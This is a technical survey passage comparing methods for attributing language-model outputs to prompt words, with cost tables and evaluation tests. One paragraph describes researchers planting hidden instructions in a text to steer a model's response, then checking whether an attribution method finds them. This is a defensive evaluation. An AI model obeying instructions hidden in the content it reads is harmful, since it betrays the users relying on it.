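Many current models write out pages of reasoning before they answer, which makes the problem much worse. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B find several linked facts in a long text, then used AttnLRP to explain its final answer. AttnLRP assigned about 80% of the importance to the reasoning, and over 90% when the reasoning was longer.

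Pan and colleagues then ignored the reasoning tokens and ranked only the words of the prompt. With extended reasoning, the share of necessary words in the top 10% fell from 26% to below 10%. A random ranking would find about 10%, so the direct scores no longer helped locate the evidence, even though the model had answered correctly. The researchers also trace importance back through the reasoning, and report that even one such step makes the explanations more faithful.

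Another option is to explain the reasoning and the answer together. In *DeltaTrace*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure how far the log-probability of the whole response falls when they mask the chosen prompt tokens, and divide the difference among those tokens. Unlike CAGE's scores, these can be negative. Because every reasoning token is part of the output, the method doesn't need to trace routes through the reasoning. But the response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so if a response has 2,000 reasoning tokens and a five-token answer, the answer supplies only five of the 2,005 terms. The scores may then mostly explain the wording of the reasoning.

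All these methods keep the generated text fixed, which can hide how much the answer depends on the prompt. Suppose the prompt asks how many pens are in 3 boxes of 4, and the model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then answers "12". If we delete the 4 from the prompt but keep the reasoning, the answer remains almost certain, but if we let the model write everything again without the 4, it no longer has the information it needs.

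*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) explicitly distinguishes between keeping the generated text fixed and generating new text. Keeping the text fixed is the right choice for explaining the particular steps a user sees, and it takes far less computation. Generating new text shows how the model's reasoning would have changed. Neither result can replace the other, so anyone who claims that a prompt word mattered should state which test they used.

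Wei and colleagues removed one sentence or step at a time in four open reasoning models and measured the effect on every later step. Reliance on the prompt was high at the start, fell as the reasoning progressed, and rose again between about 50% and 80% of the way through. The researchers suspect the models were then checking their answers against the question, but they haven't tested this. If the pattern holds up, a single score for the prompt's importance would hide large differences between stages of the reasoning.

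The same difficulty arises when an AI agent works through many messages and tool calls. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline agent that promises a customer a full refund from travel insurance. Direct scores point to the preceding message, which confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance. Tracing further back leads to an earlier decision by the agent, and from there to the customer's health reason and a booking record that lists the insurance.

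With the two best attention-based methods, tracing back raised the proportion of original sources found in one set of such conversations from 18% to 87% on average. GPT-4.1 generated the conversations, but the attention weights came from other models. Language models also produced the reference answers, and people checked samples of them. The result therefore shows that tracing back can find where the information in a reply entered the conversation, but not that GPT-4.1 used the information in the way the trace suggests.

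## Which methods measure the importance of inputs to a generated text?

Most people who read attention weights as explanations want to know which input words mattered to the output. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why these people don't measure that directly. Methods for input importance cover everything the model does between the input embeddings and the output, while an attention weight reflects only one point in that process. These methods also don't require anyone to work out what an internal state contains or which words it came from.

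Bastings and Filippova also found it odd that researchers in the 2019 dispute tested attention by comparing it with gradients, since anyone who trusts gradients as the standard could use them instead. Gradients take little computation, requiring only one forward and one backward pass through the model. Attention may not even be the best guide to word alignment. Bastings and Filippova cite a 2019 study by Ding and colleagues in which importance methods gave better alignments.

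Their argument is hard to fault for developers who want faithful scores for input words. But it leaves open which importance method to use, and the choice matters. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Most of the methods explain a single number, such as the log-probability of the answer the model gave to a prompt x:

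f(x) = log P(answer | x)

The answer stays fixed while the method changes the prompt or calculates how f would respond to a change.

### Gradients

Researchers often multiply a token's gradient by its embedding, because the gradient alone measures only how sensitive the model's output f is to that token. If f = 3x and x is 0, the gradient is 3, but the input contributes nothing to the output.

Gradients fail to measure an input's importance when the output has levelled off. Suppose a prompt has two sentences, a and b, and either is enough to support the answer. A score for the answer could then be min(a + b, 1), where each sentence counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. With both present, a tiny change to either has no effect on the score, so both gradients are zero.

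Integrated Gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline b, such as a prompt whose embeddings are all zero. It moves from the baseline to the real prompt in m equal steps and averages the gradients along the way:

importance of token i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (average gradient for token i along the path)

In the example, the score rises during the first half of the path and is flat during the second. The average gradient is therefore 0.5 for each sentence, and so is the importance. The two scores add up to 1, which is the whole difference between the full prompt and the baseline. This is the completeness rule:

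sum of all importance scores = f(x) − f(b)

The method needs m forward and backward passes, and the result depends on the baseline and the path. A zero embedding and the points between it and a real embedding don't correspond to words, so the model processes inputs it never saw in training.

Completeness also requires the model to be a reasonably smooth function of its input, and many current models aren't. In a mixture-of-experts model, a slight change to the input can make the router send a token to different networks. The output then jumps, but the gradients on either side don't reflect the jump.

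Nguyen measured the gap between the sum of the scores and the real change in output on OLMoE-1B-7B, using 60 questions. The median gap was 56% of the real change with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen fixed the routing to match that of the real prompt, the gap fell to 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200.

Fixing the router's choices makes the scores add up better, but it also changes what they mean, because they no longer include a word's influence on which network a token is sent to. The earlier methods that held attention weights fixed similarly left out a word's influence on those weights.

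Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, tried to catch what gradients miss by adding other measures. HETA scores each token's importance to one next token:

importance of token i = Mᵢ × (βSᵢ + γIᵢ)

- M is the token's share of the attention that reaches the output position, calculated with attention rollout and the sizes of the value vectors.
- S measures curvature, or how quickly the gradient itself changes.
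- I is the change in the next-token probabilities when the method masks the token, measured by KL divergence.
- β and γ set the balance between curvature and masking. Pramanik and colleagues set both to 0.5.

Curvature helps at points like the bottom of a valley, where the slope is zero but any move raises the output. It doesn't help where the output has levelled off, because the curvature there is also close to zero. Pramanik and colleagues illustrate the weakness of gradients with the function log(1 + e^z) at very negative z. At z = −10, its slope and curvature are both about 0.00005.

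In the example with two sufficient sentences, masking just one of them changes nothing either, so HETA would give both a score of zero. HETA also needs more time and memory than simpler methods, and its scores, like attention weights, can't be negative.

### Removing parts of the prompt

The most direct measure, leave-one-out, is how much f falls when one part of the prompt is removed. For a prompt of 50 sentences, this takes 50 extra runs. *AttriBoT* (2024) collects approximations that need less compute, including one that replaces the large model with a smaller one. The smaller the replacement, the less closely its scores matched those of the large model.

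This method works poorly when inputs are redundant. In the example with two sufficient sentences, each gets a score of zero, even though the answer depends on having one of them.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by considering every combination. Imagine adding the sentences to an empty prompt one by one, and recording how much f rises when sentence i arrives. Its Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders:

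φᵢ = sum over all subsets S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

If two sentences are each sufficient on their own, whichever is added first raises the score by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.5, its average over the two orders. Shapley values also satisfy completeness, which means they sum to the difference between the scores for the full prompt and the empty one.

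Exact values are impossible to compute for long prompts. A prompt of fifty sentences has 2⁵⁰ subsets, or about 1.1 quadrillion. Scoring them all at a thousand runs a second would take around 36,000 years, so researchers estimate the values from a sample of the subsets.

Researchers also have to decide how to represent an absent word. Sarpong and Commey describe three common choices, which are to replace it with a fixed baseline, a random draw from typical data, or a random draw that fits the remaining words. The last two give the same Shapley values only when the parts of the input are independent, but words in a text depend on one another.

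Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, use replacements that fit. Their method scores the context tokens for one generated token at a time:

1. It picks 30% of the context tokens at random and has RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, fill those positions with plausible words.
2. It measures how far the generated token's probability falls.
3. It raises the scores of the replaced tokens according to the size of the fall, and lowers the others.
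4. It repeats these steps until the model can do without the least important 70% of the context. The test is whether the generated token stays among the model's top three predictions when RoBERTa replaces those tokens.

ReAGent needs only the model's output probabilities, so it works without access to internal states. But it took an average of 108 to 364 steps per generated token, depending on the model, and Zhao and Shan averaged three runs.

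Zhao and Shan's results don't clearly show that plausible replacements give more faithful scores than random words. Random replacements scored higher on one of the two measures of faithfulness in all six models. The plausible words mainly saved time, because random replacements needed thousands of steps.

### Fitting a simple model to random removals

Testing every combination is impossible, but a sample may be enough to predict the rest. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this for the sources in a prompt, which are usually sentences:

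1. They remove each source with a probability of one half and score the original answer with what remains.
2. They repeat this with new random removals, 32 times in the cheapest version.
3. They fit a linear model that predicts the answer's probability p from which sources were present:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ c + w₁v₁ + … + w_n v_n

Each v is 1 if the source was present and 0 if not, c is a constant, and the fitted w is the source's importance. The left-hand side maps probabilities from the range 0 to 1 onto the whole number line, where a linear model fits better. The fit also penalizes the size of the w values, which sets most of them to exactly zero.

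In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimated the importance of 98 sentences from 32 runs. This is possible because an answer usually depends on only a few sources. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sources that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sources.

ContextCite can explain any statement in the answer using one set of runs with different sources removed. With 32 removals, it matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, average attention and text similarity on three tasks and two models. It also did better than Kernel SHAP, which uses a similar fit to estimate Shapley values but gives the most influence to runs with almost all or almost none of the sources present.

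The linear model can't represent sources that duplicate each other. If the score is 1 when either of two sentences is present and 0 otherwise, a linear fit has an intercept of 0.25 and gives each sentence a weight of 0.5, so it predicts 1.25 when both are present. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest holding out a few removals to check the model's predictions, which is sensible because it tests the explanation of the particular answer the user cares about.

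Like other direct scores, ContextCite's scores can miss influence that passes through the model's own earlier words. If the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old.", the source that gave the birth year may get no credit for the age.

The linear model's predictions were less accurate for single words than for sentences, because an answer may depend on many words, and words depend more strongly on one another than sentences do.

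### Averaging over the words that could have been there

Removing a word leaves a gap, and any single replacement is arbitrary. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over every token in the vocabulary instead:

importance of token i = log [ P(answer | prompt) / P(answer | prompt with token i unknown) ]

To get the lower probability, the method puts each vocabulary token in position i, calculates how likely the answer would be, and weights the results by how well each token fits the rest of the prompt. A language model predicts each token only from the ones before it, so the method uses Bayes' rule to account for the words after position i.

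Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9. With the country's name hidden, the model might give "France" a probability of 0.2 and other countries a total of 0.8. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.01 when another country replaces "France", its average probability across all the countries is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.188. The importance of "France" is then log(0.9 / 0.188) = 1.57.

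The score measures what a word adds to the rest of the prompt, so it can be low even for a word the model uses. If an earlier sentence makes "France" easy to guess, raising its probability from 0.2 to 0.99, its importance falls to 0.01, although the model may use the word just as much as before.

A negative score means that other words would have made the answer more likely, which can help with debugging. A small Llama model gave a muddled reply to a prompt that labelled a text "Passage" and asked when the Cassini probe was launched. The second half of "Passage" had a negative score because the model preferred the ending of "Sentence". When Shilpika and colleagues changed the label to "Sentence", the model answered 1997.

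The method needs only output probabilities and has no settings to choose, but it takes an enormous amount of computation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it requires about 100,000 calculations for each position in the prompt. Shilpika and colleagues tested it on seven short prompts and models with fewer than two billion parameters. They plan to try using only the most likely replacements.

### Attention weights as a trained predictor

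Attention weights cost almost nothing to collect, since the model computes them anyway. The simplest way to turn them into importance scores is to average them over all heads, but this worked much better for some models than for others. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learn how much each head should count:

importance of source i = θ₁A₁ᵢ + θ₂A₂ᵢ + … + θ_H A_Hᵢ

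Here A is the total attention that a head pays to the source, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and θ is the head's learned coefficient. Suppose that only the first of two sentences contains the answer to a question:

| | Relevant sentence | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from head 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Attention from head 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Learned coefficients of 1 and 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.17 |

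The average picks the wrong sentence, while the learned coefficients pick the right one because they mostly ignore head 2.

To learn the coefficients for the AT2 method, the researchers collect 2,000 examples and remove random sources from each one 32 times, which takes about 64,000 runs. They then adjust the coefficients until the predicted effects of the removals correlate as closely as possible with the real ones. After that, AT2 can score a new answer in less than half the time of a single run, even if it has to recompute the attention weights.

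AT2 did better than gradients and average attention on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. It did about as well as fitting a new linear model to the results of many removals for each answer. The coefficients also worked on tasks outside the training examples, and on whole sentences even though training used single tokens. For the reasoning model, the sources included the sentences of its written reasoning.

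Researchers can therefore test what attention weights mean, even if they can't read the internal states. They don't have to assume that a weight on a state is a weight on the word at that position. The method gives a head a large coefficient if its weight helps predict the effect of removing the source, and a small one otherwise. This also partly answers Bastings and Filippova, because attention can be worth using to measure input importance once researchers have used removals to find which heads to trust.

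However, the meaning is statistical, so a head that is a good guide in most texts can be wrong in the one under study. The coefficients are also specific to one model, and because the method adds up the sources separately, it has the same problem with duplicates as ContextCite.

AT2's training removes a source by blocking all attention to it. In models such as Qwen3.6-27B, information from the source could still pass through the running memory, so researchers would have to delete the source's text.

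*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to parts of an image, using the attention from every head to predict what would happen if a given part were hidden from the model. The method learns only from cases where the model answered correctly, so it may be less reliable for explaining mistakes, which are often what people most want explained.

### What one answer costs

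The table compares the methods for a prompt of 50 sentences and one answer. For methods that score single tokens, the comparison assumes a prompt of 1,000 tokens, an answer of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

| Method | Extra computation |
|---|---|
| Gradient times embedding | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward and 50 backward passes |
| Leave-one-out | 50 runs |
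| Exact Shapley values | 2⁵⁰ runs, about 1.1 quadrillion |
| ReAGent | Roughly 30,000 to 110,000 runs |
| ContextCite | 32 runs |
| Averaging over the vocabulary | About 100 million runs |
| AT2 | Less than half a run, after about 64,000 runs of training |

The ReAGent estimate assumes that the step counts from Zhao and Shan's much shorter prompts also apply here. HETA isn't in the table because the compute it needs depends heavily on how it approximates the curvature. It also has to mask each prompt token and repeat the process for each token of the answer.

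Including training, AT2 uses less total compute than ContextCite after about 2,000 answers. It therefore suits a company that explains thousands of answers from one model, while ContextCite or leave-one-out would be better for explaining a single answer. With 50 sentences, the difference between ContextCite's 32 runs and leave-one-out's 50 is small. With 500 sentences, leave-one-out would need 500 runs, but ContextCite might need only slightly more than 32 if few of the sentences matter.

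### How researchers judge the methods

Researchers most often judge a method by removing parts of the input, called sources, and measuring how the answer's probability changes. The top-k drop is the fall in the answer's log-probability when they remove the k highest-scoring sources. To compute the linear datamodeling score (LDS), they remove random sets of sources many times and add up the scores of the sources that remain each time. The LDS measures how closely the ranking of these totals matches the ranking of the answer's actual probabilities.

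Both tests suit methods that learn from removals. ContextCite fits its scores to random removals and AT2 trains on them, so both are roughly optimized for a high LDS. A high LDS shows that they can predict the effects of new removals, which is useful, but not that the effect of removing an input is the right measure of its importance.

Completeness is a different standard, and it can conflict with removal tests. Integrated Gradients often violated completeness on OLMoE-1B-7B, but Nguyen found that its token rankings beat random rankings for 91% of the generated tokens in tests that deleted the top-ranked tokens, and for 78% in tests that added them back. The size of the completeness gap correlated only weakly with performance on either test (rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.22).

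A method can therefore rank words usefully even when its scores don't add up. However, a random ranking is easy to beat, because the ranking included the model's own earlier words and a method could do fairly well just by favouring the most recent ones.

Researchers can test these methods by planting the cause of a response in the input. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in a text to make the model give a particular response, then checked whether ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first. They report that it did more than 95% of the time, but their detailed results were 98.8% for one attack on Llama-3-8B, and 90% and 85% for two attacks on Phi-3-mini. This is a good test because the model is unlikely to have given that response without the instruction.

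Pramanik and colleagues used a weaker version of this test. They joined a passage from a story to a science passage and asked a question about the science. A method scored well if it gave importance to the science passage and not to the story. In their example, the question is where in a plant photosynthesis mainly takes place, which most language models can answer without any passage. If the model answered from memory, a faithful method should give the science passage little importance, but the test would count that as a failure.

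Pramanik and colleagues report scores of 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA, but the score as defined can't exceed 1. It is the share of importance on the relevant words minus the share on the story, and all the shares add up to 1. The reported numbers must measure something other than the defined score.

Their comparison on older benchmarks is also unreliable. For GPT-J, all six ContextCite figures match, to two decimal places, the six-model averages that Zhao and Shan had published for gradient times embedding. The figures for three other methods match Zhao and Shan's averages for different methods in the same way. ReAGent scores 1.68 in one of these tests, but 5.48 on the same model and task in Zhao and Shan's paper. HETA may still be a good method, but these results don't show that it is better than the others.

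ReAGent was best in more than half of Zhao and Shan's own tests, but no method was best on every model, task and measure.

### What importance scores can hide

Removing part of a prompt can change the meaning of the rest. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "He" refer to John. Bastings and Filippova warn that an output may also change simply because the damaged text is unlike anything in the training data. The model's confidence would then fall even if the missing word provided no useful information.

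Replacing a word with a plausible alternative, or blocking the model's attention to it, avoids broken sentences. But a replacement can add false information, and blocking attention puts the model in a situation that never arose in training. If two ways of removing a word give it very different importance scores, there may be no fact about which score is right.

Redundancy causes a different problem. The table below gives the scores for two sentences, first when either one is enough for the answer and then when the model needs both. In the second case, the answer's score is a × b.

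| Method | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Linear fit to all combinations | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Leave-one-out can distinguish sentences that can replace each other from sentences that have to work together, but it can't distinguish a pair of duplicates from a pair of irrelevant sentences. The last three methods detect the duplicates but give exactly the same scores whether the sentences can replace each other or have to work together. Using leave-one-out with one of these methods, or removing both sentences at once, makes the sentences' roles much clearer.

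Importance scores don't show how the model used an input. For the question about whether a banana is yellow, a good method would probably highlight "yellow" and "banana", but it wouldn't reveal the concordance and discordance heads that compare them. Measuring from input to output avoids interpreting the model's internal states, but it misses the information in them.

### Choosing a method

| Question | Suitable method |
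|---|---|
| Did this one passage affect the answer? | Remove it and score the answer again |
| Which of many passages did this answer depend on? | ContextCite, with a few removals kept back as a check |
| The same, for thousands of answers from one model | AT2, if the model uses attention in every layer |
| Do several passages carry the same information? | Remove them together, or estimate Shapley values |
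| Which words affected one next token, if the model's parameters are available? | Integrated Gradients, relevance propagation or UNPACK, checked by removal |
| The same, with only output probabilities | ReAGent |
| Would a different word in a short prompt have made the answer more likely? | Averaging over the vocabulary |
| Does a passage support what the model wrote? | None of these: compare the passage with the statement |
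| How did the model use the words? | Learned features and interventions on the model |
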